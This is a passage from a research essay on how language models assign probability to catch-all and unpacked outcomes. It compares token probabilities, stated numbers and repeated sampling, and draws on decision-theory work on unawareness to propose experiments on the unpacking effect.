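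Suppose "other" gets 23% on the short list, while on the long list the five added players get 5% each and "other" gets 18%. The same set of players then gets a total of 23% on the short list and 43% on the long list, a gap of 20 points.

One can also run the test in reverse by moving a single named outcome into "other." If Curry has 17% and "other" has 23%, then removing Curry's name should raise "other" to 40%. A model that follows the ratio rule would instead divide Curry's share among all the remaining entries in proportion to their probabilities, and "other" would rise only to 23/83, or 28%. A pull toward equal shares would move "other" toward 1/6 on the short list and 1/11 on the long one, whatever the subject.

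These comparisons can reveal an inconsistency, but the researcher has to wait for the results to see which list gives the better number. If a model gives "other" an average probability of 25% over 400 questions and "other" turns out to be correct in 180 of them, or 45%, the model's average is 20 points too low. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the 45% is about 2.5 points, compared with about 12 points for Steinhardt's 18 weeks.

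The averages could match by luck, so each forecast for "other" also needs its own score. If half the questions resemble the basketball one, where "other" has a 65% chance, and half resemble the box office one, where it has a 1% chance, a model that always gives 33% is right on average but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of question. Its expected Brier score for "other" would be 0.22, compared with 0.12 for a model that gives 65% for the first kind and 1% for the second.

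People who write questions usually name the outcomes they consider likely, so a model can reasonably treat a name's presence on the list as evidence for that outcome. Choosing the names by a fixed rule, such as last season's top five scorers, and telling the model the rule would remove most of that evidence. The prompts should leave out market prices, and the prompts for both lists should include the same news from the same day. "Nothing happens by the deadline" needs its own entry, or the probability a model assigns to it will be mistaken for the probability of an unlisted outcome.

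Existing records could supply half of the answer sooner. When an event on Kalshi can have at most one winner and every listed market resolves to "no", something unlisted has happened. Counting such events would show how often "other" wins on lists that people use. Sports make up 76% of the events in Prophet Arena, and a list of the teams in a match is normally complete, so the count would be more informative for politics and entertainment.

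## Token probabilities, stated numbers and repeated answers

A forecasting form lists "other" as an entry with its own number. An open question has no preset entries, so a researcher has to work out a category's probability from the model's answers. The right way to do this and the meaning of any leftover probability both depend on the readout.

Suppose a prompt tells a model that a friend is late for dinner and asks for a reason in a few words. The model's possible answers have these (invented) probabilities:

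| Complete answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Heavy traffic" | 24% |
| "A missed train" | 12% |
| "A flat tyre" | 5% |
| "A travel problem" | 1% |
| "Overslept" | 18% |
| "Forgot the time" | 10% |
| Anything else | 30% |

### Adding up the answers to one prompt

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model begins with "heavy" 30% of the time, and then writes "traffic" and stops 80% of the time, "heavy traffic" gets 24%. To get the probability of an outcome, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, add up all the responses that state it:

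P(outcome) = Σ P(response), over every response that states the outcome

They put responses that state no valid outcome in a class of their own.

The four travel answers in the table total 42%. The total is the same whether a researcher reports them as one category or on four lines, because each complete answer belongs to exactly one line. Regrouping the answers to a fixed prompt therefore cannot produce subadditivity or partition dependence, even if the model's judgments are badly incoherent, so matching totals are not evidence of coherence.

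The 1% for "a travel problem" is the probability that the model uses those words, not the probability that travel is to blame. It is far below the 41% for the three specific causes because someone who blames traffic usually says "traffic", so the gap is not evidence of subadditivity.

The sum must also use the probabilities of complete answers. The probability that an answer begins with "heavy traffic" includes the probability of "heavy traffic and a flat tyre", so adding the probabilities of opening words can count the same answer twice.

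Some studies score answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities instead of the product, to avoid penalising long answers. These scores do not add up as probabilities do. Suppose each answer has three tokens, with two equally likely options at each step. Each of the eight possible answers has a probability of 1/8 but a geometric mean of 1/2, so the scores total 4 instead of 1. Such scores can still rank answers, but summing them gives a category a higher total simply because it has more sub-cases.

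### What lies outside the scored phrases

A researcher can score only a limited number of phrases. In the example, 30% of the probability lies outside them. Some of that 30% belongs to unlisted causes, such as a sick child, but some belongs to other wordings of listed causes, such as "stuck in traffic", and some to text that names no cause, such as "Hard to say without more information." The 30% is therefore not the model's probability for "other".

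Ari Holtzman and colleagues described a related problem, *surface form competition*, in 2021. Probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, so a good answer can score below a worse one if most of its probability goes to synonyms. They proposed dividing each answer's probability by the probability of the same words after a short, neutral prompt. This helps rank answers because it corrects for wordings that are rare in general. But the results are ratios that can exceed 1 and can't be added to get the probability of a category.

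*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) handles synonyms by deciding in advance which phrases mean the same thing and adding their probabilities. Phrases that match none of the declared meanings go into an extra category called "unexpressed". In a medical example, "urgent review" has a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" has 15%, so the urgent category gets 60%. If a rewritten prompt changes these to 20% and 40%, the most likely phrase changes but the category stays at 60%.

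Many commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. A companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), treats the missing probability as unknown instead of as zero. In the dinner example, the probability of travel is therefore between 42%, if none of the unscored answers blame travel, and 72%, if all of them do. Without examining more of the answers, a researcher can honestly report only that range.

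Researchers often avoid the range by dropping the unscored answers and rescaling the rest to 100%. Travel then gets 42/70, or 60%. If they had not scored "forgot the time", travel would get 42/60, or 70%. The model and the prompt are the same both times, so this partition dependence comes entirely from the researchers' arithmetic, as it does when forecasting software rescales a list with no catch-all.

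Rescaling also magnifies mistakes. Let m be a lower limit on the share of probability that the declared meanings cover, and let e be the total error from phrases put in the wrong group, left out or given the wrong probability. Dixon proves that, when e is less than m, the errors in the rescaled probabilities add up to at most

2e / m

If e is 3 points, the limit is 7.5 points when the declared meanings cover 80% of the probability and 30 points when they cover 20%. Rescaled token probabilities are therefore hard to judge unless the study also reports how much probability the scored phrases had before rescaling.

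Even when a model puts almost all of its probability on the listed phrases, how it spreads that probability may not reflect uncertainty about the event. In one experiment, Dixon gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini 520 scenarios with exact correct probabilities for three states, and three codes to answer with. The models put over 99.999% of their probability on the codes, but how evenly they spread it had a correlation of about zero with how uncertain the evidence left the answer. After Dixon fitted a correction on separate scenarios, the correlation rose to 0.74. The token probabilities contained information about the right answer, but they could not be read directly as degrees of belief.

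### Changing the prompt

The additivity argument holds for one fixed prompt. Naming the sub-cases in the question changes the prompt, which may change the probability of every possible answer. Unpacking effects are therefore possible, as are other effects of rewording.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the preceding text can affect an answer's score. They collected answers from five open models on four sets of factual questions, then scored the same answers after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. These scores are geometric means, so they can be compared but not added. Most of the change came from the instruction rather than from where in the text the answer began.

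The score is probably low because the answer to a bare question can be worded in many ways, so the probability is split between "Paris" and replies such as "The capital of France is Paris". An instruction to give only a guess makes most of the other wordings unlikely. The score can therefore rise a great deal without any change in the model's judgment of how likely Paris is to be correct.

Rewording has a much smaller effect when the permitted answers are fixed. With Dixon's three codes, the two models' corrected probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of cases after the prompt was paraphrased. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the three states, without changing the information, lowered these figures to 71% and 81%. An experimenter comparing "a travel problem" with "heavy traffic, a missed train or another travel problem" should therefore allow the same short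 replies to both questions, keep everything else in the same order and include a paraphrase control.

If the prompt lists the options, the probabilities also depend on the list, as Rajput and colleagues found with Jev. Adding up the probabilities afterwards is still legitimate, but the total is specific to that list.

### Counting repeated answers

Sample frequencies add up for the same reason as token probabilities. If 12 of 50 answers are about traffic, 6 are about a missed train and 3 are about some other travel problem, then 21 of the 50, or 42%, are about travel. Whoever sorts the answers can group "stuck in traffic" with "heavy traffic", which removes most of the trouble with paraphrases. The sorting rule still has to put each answer in exactly one category, or "Traffic made her miss the train" would count twice.

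Counting repeated answers adds random error. With 50 answers, the standard error of a 42% estimate is about 7 points. For a 5-point difference between two wordings to equal two standard errors, each wording would need about 780 answers.

The sampling temperature can also introduce partition dependence. Suppose three travel causes have 20% each and "overslept" has 40%, and every answer is a single token. At a temperature of 1, travel gets 60% of the answers. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which gives 0.12 for the three travel causes together and 0.16 for "overslept", so travel's share falls to 43%. If the model had used one phrase for all travel problems, with a probability of 60%, the same temperature would have raised travel to 69%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so travel never appears. Low temperatures therefore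 reduce the share of a category whose probability is spread over many answers, which is the reverse of the usual effect of unpacking.

#### Answers that have not appeared yet

An outcome that never appears in the sample gets a frequency of zero, although the model might have named it on the next try. The *Good–Turing* estimate, a method from statistics, gives the total probability of all such answers:

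unseen share ≈ (number of different answers seen exactly once) / (number of answers collected)

If six reasons appear once each among 50 answers, the estimate is 6/50, or 12%. To see why this works, take away one of the 50 answers and ask whether it appears among the other 49. For six of the 50 it does not. So if any one of them had arrived last, it would have had a 12% chance of being new. More exactly, if answer i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of the estimate from n answers is

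Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the expected probability of the answers still unseen after n − 1 draws.

The estimate depends on the sorting rule, because counting "traffic jam" and "heavy traffic" as different answers creates more answers that appear only once. It also gives only a total, so it doesn't show how much of the 12% would be answers that cite travel.

More importantly, it estimates what the model would say, not what will happen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contains two examples that illustrate the difference, although it does not apply the estimate to them. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date appeared once, so the estimate of the unseen share is 3/3, or 100%, and a fourth request probably would have produced another new date. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the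 same model answered "2" or "3" every time. If each number appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though the correct answer, 1, never appeared.

Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to training data instead of repeated answers. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. That figure reflects gaps in the model's information, which counting its answers cannot measure.

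### Numbers that a model writes

The way a model generates text does not ensure that its stated probabilities add up. Rounding alone can make separate answers subadditive. If a model never writes less than 5% for anything possible, its answers for ten rare causes will total at least 50%, however low its answer for the whole category. The surplus grows as the category is divided more finely, even if naming a sub-case does not make it seem more likely.

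The probability left over is also an unreliable guide to what a model would state for a catch-all. If a model writes 40% for traffic, 20% for a missed train and 20% for oversleeping, the missing 20% may stand for other causes, or the model may have written round numbers that don't reach 100%. If a separate prompt asks about "any other reason", the model might write 10%, and that reply, not the remainder, is its stated probability for the catch-all.

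The answer scale also affects the probabilities that models state. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models probability problems in prose and asked for several estimates of each answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, 40 of 128 replies included an estimate that matched one of the percentages in the problem. On a scale from 0 to 13, only one reply did, but the average error was about 7 points higher. The matches could be coincidences, but the change shows how much a stated number depends on the scale the model has to use.

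#### Three options, together or apart

Jhang also tested whether models give better probabilities for three options when they judge them together or separately. Exactly one of the options had to be true, and the right probabilities were known. Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6 each judged 64 sets of options in each of three ways:

- in one reply, with an instruction to make the probabilities total 100%
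- in one reply, without that instruction
- in three separate conversations, one for each option

The models gave weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged into one probability per option. The errors in the table are average distances from the correct probability, in percentage points.

| | Average total | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling | Right option ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
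| Together, told to total 100% | 102.6% | 9.05 | 8.67 | 77.7% |
| Together, not told | 101.1% | 7.63 | 7.40 | 81.6% |
| Separately | 100.3% | 8.44 | 6.96 | 80.1% |

The separate answers totalled 100.3% on average, so they show no overall subadditivity. But rescaling reduced their error by 1.5 points, much more than it did for the other two methods. Rescaling would have changed almost nothing if nearly every set had already totalled 100%, so many sets must have totalled well over 100% and others well under.

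The instruction to total 100% did not help. After rescaling, the error was 1.3 points lower with one reply without the instruction, a difference only just distinguishable from zero, and 1.7 points lower with separate questions. The experiment found no clear difference in error between those two methods, and no clear difference in how often the models ranked the right option first. For a complete list like this one, asking once without the instruction and rescaling afterwards gave similar errors to asking separately, with one question instead of three.

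The three options covered every possibility, so the experiment did not compare a category with its parts. It also used problems with exact answers that a model can calculate, so its totals are a poor guide to what a model would write about a friend who is running late.

Answering the questions together did make a small difference to a test of the conjunction rule in newer models. Jhang gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 character sketches and asked for the probabilities of two statements, A and B, and of "B and A". The probability of "B and A" minus the probability of B was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when each question had its own conversation than when one reply covered them all. A model that gives all the numbers in one reply can take the rule into account, but Jhang notes that the two conditions also differ in other ways.

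Jhang also found that asking the models to attach weights to their estimates raised the average error on one set of problems by 2.75 points. Most of that increase came from requesting the weights rather than from using them in the calculation, since ignoring the weights in the same replies changed the error by only 0.05 points.

### Stated numbers compared with repeated answers

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gives the clearest comparison of stated numbers and repeated answers on the same targets. Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it wrote 70% and 30%.

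They measured such gaps with the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Between 100/0 and 70/30, it is 0.30. Across five target distributions, the average distance was 0.52 for repeated answers and 0.03 for stated numbers. Asking the model to reason step by step first reduced the average for repeated answers only to 0.43.

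A model can describe these targets by copying numbers from its prompt, so the 0.03 is weak evidence about its judgment. Opinion surveys are a harder test, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. On 100 survey questions, GPT-4o's stated distributions were 0.22 away from the real results. When it answered each question repeatedly, with a different description of a respondent each time, the distribution of its answers was 0.46 away. The two methods used different prompts, but the gap remained when Jang and colleagues matched the descriptions to actual respondents.

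Later training seems to be a large part of the cause. In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released each stage of its training, the distance between sampled answers and their targets rose from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.44 at the end. Jang and colleagues found an increase in three other model families as well.

The fault can already be present in the token probabilities, before any sampling. Arabi and colleagues described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the model gave "heads" a token probability of 67.8%. On five common types of distribution, the model correctly stated the type and its parameters at least 90% of the time but still sampled badly. Larger versions they tested were no better, but training the small model specifically for this task reduced the probability of "heads" from 67.8% to 4.1%.

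Results from other tasks are similar. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated and sampled distributions with human data on nine tasks, and for most general-purpose models the stated distributions were closer to the human data. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites a study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which stated distributions did better than token probabilities.

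That doesn't make the stated number the model's real belief and the others distortions of it, because the prompts often ask for different things. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model either repeatedly answered with a single travel destination or listed probabilities for many. The single answers were nearly always the same, while the top five destinations in the lists had only about half the total probability. Someone who thinks Paris is slightly more likely than Rome should name Paris every time when asked for the one best answer. Repetition is a failure only when the prompt asks for a random draw, as it did in the coin and A/B experiments.

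A stated probability can be similarly ambiguous. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) discusses a method in which a model writes several answers with a probability beside each. The method's developers compared these probabilities with how often each answer occurs in a large body of text. Matching those frequencies is reasonable when the goal is varied writing, but they may differ from how often events happen. For example, people may mention traffic more often than it delays them.

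Stated numbers are not always more accurate than token probabilities either. On 200 short market reports, Dixon got the right one of four labels 88.5% of the time using grouped phrase probabilities, compared with 81.5% using the numbers the same model wrote. Kim and Kang found that which method does better can depend on the prompt used for the token scores. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 70% of the time with stated numbers, compared with 57% for token scores after the bare question and 76% for token scores after the original prompt.

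### Which comparisons are valid

A fair test of the unpacking effect measures probability the same way for the packed and unpacked wordings. For token probabilities, both questions should allow the same answers, usually "yes" and "no", and the study should report how much probability those answers had before rescaling. For stated numbers, the study should ask each question in a separate conversation and use the same answer scale. For repeated answers, it should use the same temperature and the same rule for sorting the answers.

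Repeated answers are the least sensitive of the three measures when a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. If naming the sub-cases raises the token probability of "a travel problem" from 55% to 65%, a model that always gives the likelier answer will give "a travel problem" every time under both wordings, and the repeated answers won't show the effect. If the rise is only from 49% to 51%, the share of "a travel problem" answers will jump from 0% to 100%.

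A test of subadditivity also needs to measure the probabilities of the parts and the whole in the same way. Comparing the sum of phrase probabilities from an open question with the probability of "yes" to a question about the category isn't valid. The two come from different prompts, and only the phrase probabilities depend on how many ways there are to word the answer.

Using different methods to measure probabilities for packed and unpacked descriptions can create a false unpacking effect. GPT-4o stated a 70% probability for option A but chose it in 100% of repeated answers. A study that used stated numbers for the packed description and repeated answers for the unpacked one would have found a 30-point effect even if unpacking had changed nothing.

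Researchers can still validly compare effect sizes across readouts, provided they measure each effect using the same readout for the packed and unpacked questions. For example, naming the sub-cases might raise stated numbers by 8 points and token probabilities by 1. The two effects could even have opposite signs, much as Qwen's totals fell on opposite sides of 100% under two readouts of the same medical questions. No published study appears to have tested both wordings of a question with all three readouts on a current model.

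## Unawareness, shifted attention or the way of answering

Suppose an experiment uses the same readout throughout and finds a clear unpacking effect. A model gives 20% to "a travel problem" as the reason a friend is late, but 28% to "a missed train or another travel problem" (both numbers are invented). There are at least three possible explanations for the eight-point difference. The model may not have considered missed trains until they appeared in the question. It may have considered them from the start but given them too little weight. Or its assessment of missed trains may have stayed the same, and the longer question may have changed only how it answers, through random variation or a tendency towards equal shares.

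This difference matters to anyone using the estimate. If the model overlooked missed trains, it probably overlooked other causes too, so it makes sense to ask it for more causes. But if naming any cause inflates the total, each additional cause named makes the estimate worse.

Unawareness can include failing to think of something one knows. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, compare two health insurance contracts. One has a $500 deductible for surgery. The other provides the same coverage but lists a $500 deductible for a laminotomy (an operation on the spine) and a $500 deductible for other surgery. A buyer who pays more for the second contract may never have heard of a laminotomy, or may know what it is but not have thought of it. Almost every ordinary cause of lateness appears in a language model's training text, so for models the question is mostly whether a known cause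 influenced a particular answer.

### When the case was missing

In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules possibilities out. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a person who instead discovers a new possibility, as Europeans did when syphilis arrived from the New World. In their theory, the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion, so the odds among them stay the same. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, write this as a formula in which every old probability p becomes (1 − δ)p if the new possibility gets probability δ.

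Let A be a travel problem, at 20%, and B everything else, at 80%. The question then mentions missed trains, which the model had not counted, and they get 10%. The new totals are

A: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28

B: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

If the model is later told that the friend did not miss a train, ordinary updating returns its probabilities to 20% and 80%, which is how the theory got its name.

In general, A rises by δ(1 − A). The rise can't be negative or exceed the probability of the new case. The theory puts no other constraints on its size. As Chakravarty and colleagues stress, the theory does not predict δ, so an experimenter needs to estimate it separately.

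Unawareness doesn't always produce an unpacking effect, though. Karni and Vierø distinguish adding a possibility from dividing one that was already counted. If the model gave 20% to "some trouble on the way" without considering what the trouble might be, naming missed trains only divides that 20%, and the total doesn't change. The absence of an unpacking effect is therefore poor evidence that a model had considered every possibility.

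Later versions of the theory also relax the prediction about odds. Karni and Vierø (2016) describe people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine and reserve some probability for them. This reserve is formally similar to the catch-all. If the 10% for missed trains comes from it, the other outcomes need not shrink. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allow a discovery to rule out some of the old outcomes, which would change the odds among groups of the old outcomes.

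### When the case had too little weight

In support theory, naming a possibility can strengthen the support for a description that already included it. Ahn and Ergin extend this idea from pairs of hypotheses to lists of any length, and from judgments to decisions. Each described event E has a weight ν(E), and its probability is

ν(E) / (sum of the weights of all the listed events)

The weight of an event can differ from the sum of the weights of its parts. If "a travel problem" has a weight of 1 and "something else" has a weight of 4, travel gets a probability of 20%. If the travel entry is then replaced by "a missed train" (weight 0.56) and "another travel problem" (weight 1), the two together get 1.56/5.56, or 28%, and "something else" gets 72%.

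These numbers are exactly the same as those from reverse Bayesianism. The odds among untouched outcomes also stay the same, because their weights haven't changed. So we can't tell from the totals or the odds whether missed trains had been absent or had only had a low weight.

A small formula makes it plain how close the two explanations are. Let c be the probability that the model gives missed trains when it takes them fully into account, x the probability of all other travel problems, and b that of everything else. If the packed question brings in only a fraction k of c, the answer is

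(x + kc) / (x + kc + b)

With x at 18%, c at 10% and b at 72%, the answer is 20% for k = 0, about 24% for k = 0.5 and 28% for k = 1. Unawareness corresponds to k = 0, and underweighting to values between 0 and 1. Ahn and Ergin doubt that anyone can completely separate unforeseen from overlooked possibilities by their effects on behaviour.

### When only the answer changed

The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that the probability of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin is 2/3. He counted three outcomes (a head on the first toss, a tail and then a head, no head at all) and treated them as equally likely. Splitting the first outcome according to the result of the second toss gives four equally likely outcomes and the right answer, 3/4. Ahn and Ergin use this as an example of a judge who gives every listed event the same weight.

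D'Alembert surely knew that a coin can land either way after a head. His total would have risen from 2/3 to 3/4 only because the list had more entries. Yet in Ahn and Ergin's framework, a person who gives everything equal weight counts as having foreseen none of the events. Their definition concerns a pattern in choices, and a well-informed person who counts entries can produce the same pattern.

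A partial pull towards equal shares raises the total too, and whether it changes the odds between the other entries depends on its form. Suppose the underlying beliefs are 60% for oversleeping, 20% for forgetting and 20% for a travel problem. Under the equal-shares formula with a = 0.25, the odds of oversleeping against forgetting are 2.29 to 1 on a list of three. Splitting the travel entry into four changes them to 2.57 to 1. Ahn and Ergin discuss another mixture, which amounts to adding a constant to every entry's probability and then rescaling. If the constant is 0.1, oversleeping and forgetting have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on any list, so their odds don't change. The probability of a travel problem still rises, from 23% as one entry to 37.5% as four equal ones.

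Noise needs less discussion, because the unreliable-memory account predicts no unpacking effect except by chance in a small sample.

### Mechanics, waiters and odd examples

Psychologists have argued about these explanations since 1978, when Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published *Fault Trees*, which studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. One diagram divided the reasons a car might not start into seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole diagram and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw it with three branches missing. The estimate for "all other problems" should then have risen by the total that the first group gave the missing branches, but it rose by only half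 that much. People who were not mechanics did worse.

The mechanics had certainly heard of the missing causes, but they may not have thought of them while looking at the shorter diagram, which would be unawareness. A strong pull towards equal shares would have the same effect even if they had forgotten nothing. Suppose a mechanic believes that the three omitted branches have a combined probability of 30% and that "all other problems" has a probability of 10%. With a at 0.58, the mechanic's answers on the full diagram are 37.5% and 12.5%. On the short diagram, "all other problems" should get the sum of these, 50%, but it gets about 31%, so it rises by only half the required amount.

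Hirt and Castellan proposed a further explanation in 1988, that people redraw the categories. Someone who sees no branch for the battery might file a flat battery under the starting system. Nothing has dropped out of consideration, and the answers may even be sensible given how that person reads the labels. The argument was still going in 1994, when Russo and Kolzow published *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*

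Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two increased its perceived importance, while adding detail to the diagram, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Extra detail names more causes, so it should remind people of those causes whether or not each has its own branch. The small effect of adding detail suggests that the number of branches mattered more than the reminders, at least for failures this familiar.

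Better evidence for attention comes from experiments that gave people a second task while they judged probabilities. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, start from the idea that people judge a possibility by comparing it with the alternatives they have in mind, so having fewer alternatives in mind should lead to higher judgments. They had 167 people play a waiter and watch what four regular customers ordered over 50 days, each from his own menu of eight dishes. The participants then judged how likely each customer was to order each dish, while holding between one and eight letters in memory. The eight judgments for a menu should have summed to 100%, but the sum averaged 262% with one letter to remember and 272% with eight.

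A second experiment, with 73 students, used a harder distraction. Participants pressed keys in response to tones, which came in either a predictable or a random order. The judgments for six of the eight dishes, which made up 88% of the orders, summed to 177% with predictable tones and 192% with random ones.

Everyone had seen every dish, so lack of knowledge can't explain the increase. In the first experiment, participants also filled in the missing letters of dish names after each judgment, and they completed as many names whether they had to remember eight letters or one. Those remembering eight letters seem to have kept the dishes in memory but compared fewer of them. But this distraction accounts for only about 10 of the 172 percentage points by which the sums exceeded 100%.

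The second experiment also came close to testing the effect of naming alone. Before each judgment, participants solved a word puzzle whose answer was sometimes a dish from the menu. They gave higher judgments to dishes that had appeared in a puzzle than to dishes the customer had ordered just as often, even though the puzzles carried no information about anyone's orders. In a third experiment, participants were distracted while learning the orders, and their later judgments were higher too. This time, the number of alternatives they could come up with accounted for the whole effect. In much the same task, then, judgments can rise either because attention is drawn to a dish or because alternatives don't come to mind.

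A fall in the total is harder to explain by unawareness, because δ(1 − A) is never negative, so discovering a case can't lower the total. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming untypical members of a category can make the category seem less likely. For example, people might judge "a fallen tree, a lost ticket or another travel problem" less likely than "a travel problem". Untypical examples probably narrow what people picture and draw attention away from the common cases that account for most of the probability.

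Even this rules out only the purest form of unawareness. Ahn and Ergin describe a car owner who knows little about engines, overestimates how many unknown parts could break, and so pays more for a warranty on "the engine" than for one that lists the parts. Someone who overcompensates for missing knowledge in this way will lower their total estimate when given the details.

### Four tests for a language model

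These arguments suggest measuring four things in a model besides its packed and unpacked answers. The table gives each explanation's simplest prediction for a real case, such as missed trains, whose mention in the question raises the total.

| | Case was absent | Case had too little weight | Pull towards equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lists the case when asked for causes | Seldom | Usually | Usually |
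| Rise compared with the case's own probability | Smaller | Smaller | Can be larger |
| Odds among untouched outcomes | Hold | Hold | Often change |
| An impossible case raises the total as well | No | No | Yes |

**Listing.** An experimenter can ask a model, in many separate conversations, why a friend might be late, and count how often it lists missed trains. If it almost always does, that is strong evidence that the model can retrieve this reason. It may still not do so when the prompt asks for a single number, because listing reasons and estimating a probability are different tasks. If the model leaves out missed trains, that is weaker evidence that it can't retrieve them, since it may just have given a short list. The experimenter should therefore ask for more reasons until nothing new appears.

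The direct question "How likely is it that she missed a train?" gives an estimate of δ. If A is at 20% and missed trains are at 10%, full unawareness predicts a rise of 8 points. A smaller rise suggests that the model had already counted part of the case. If the model gives missed trains only 3%, neither absence nor low weight can explain a rise of 8 points, so something else must have changed.

The direct question can't show that the model had already considered missed trains, because the question mentions them. It can also overstate δ. At the error rate of 0.14 that fitted Jev's average answers, a belief of 3% is reported as 16%, so almost any rise would appear to fall within δ.

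Probability estimates are most informative when a part gets a higher estimate than the whole. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman that Ahn and Ergin discuss, people estimated that more seven-letter words end in "ing" than have "n" as their sixth letter, although every word of the first kind is also one of the second. Everybody knows words that end in "ing", but people must have left many of them out when estimating how many words have "n" as their sixth letter. A model that gives 12% to a missed train and 9% to any travel problem would likewise have left out cases it knows about, provided the difference remains when the question is repeated and paraphrased.

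If naming missed trains changes the odds of oversleeping against forgetting, that counts against the simple versions of both unawareness and underweighting. If the odds hold, there could still be a pull that adds a constant to every entry. The test also requires precision. In the example above, splitting one entry into four moved the log-odds by 0.12, which is less than a single irrelevant option typically moved Jev's. The experimenter therefore first needs to measure how far the odds move when an added entry of the same length is irrelevant. The comparison should exclude any catch-all, because a newly discovered possibility may take its probability from there.

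Teleporters don't exist, so "a missed train, a broken teleporter or another travel problem" has the same probability as "a missed train or another travel problem". If a language model gives the first a higher probability, the increase might come from the extra words, from counting causes, or from a habit of leaving a few per cent for anything a prompt mentions, but it can't come from discovering a real cause of delay. Ahn and Ergin's model allows for such a habit if the judge's weights never fall below some positive minimum.

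The teleporter may also lead a model to treat the friend as a science fiction character, or it may lower the total as an untypical example does. If the total doesn't change, two effects might therefore have cancelled out. Splitting the travel entry by whether an unrelated coin lands heads or tails avoids this problem, because both cases are possible and neither gives the model new information. If impossible cases have no effect while real ones raise the total, the answer-format explanation looks weak, but the model may still have either overlooked the real cases or given them too little weight.

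### What a fresh conversation makes possible

An experimenter cannot make a human subject forget a possibility after mentioning it. In one version of Ahn and Ergin's model, descriptions can therefore only become more detailed over time. For the same reason, experimenters give the two wordings to different people and compare averages, which mixes the effect of the wording with differences between the groups.

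A language model keeps no trace of an earlier conversation if any memory feature is off. As long as the company has not changed the model in between, the same model can answer the listing question, the direct question, and both the packed and unpacked wordings in separate conversations, each as if it were the first. This is a large advantage over human subjects here.

However, a reasoning model can reason differently about the same case in each fresh conversation. For example, missed trains may come up in one run but not in the next. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

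Their method could turn this nuisance into a test of unawareness. A researcher would have a model reason several times about why the friend is late, without suggesting any causes, and then continue each saved text twice, once with the packed question and once with the unpacked one. If unawareness is responsible, the rise in probability should be large after texts that never mention trains and close to zero after texts that do. A pull towards equal shares should produce about the same rise in both groups.

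Written reasoning may leave out something that still influences the answer, and the runs that mention trains may differ in other ways. The experimenter can partly address this by editing the model's saved reasoning, which is impossible with a human subject such as a mechanic. Inserting one sentence about missed trains, while leaving the question packed, introduces the case without changing the form of the question. A neutral sentence of the same length would serve as the control.

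### Is there one belief to shift?

Naming a case can shift its weight within a model's belief only if the model has a belief, meaning something stable behind its different answers. Smolin and Wilder tested for such beliefs in three settings: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will have the higher average. Each setting had 500 cases, each with 16 prompts. Three prompts asked for the probability, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. The other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

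Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a decision with two options, their model is

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z)

where α and β take one value for each prompt, and β is positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. A second hidden number did not detectably improve them. For the best models, one stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable and changed their decisions more with the framing, often demanding a higher probability before they would act when the prompt presented the choice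 as a bet.

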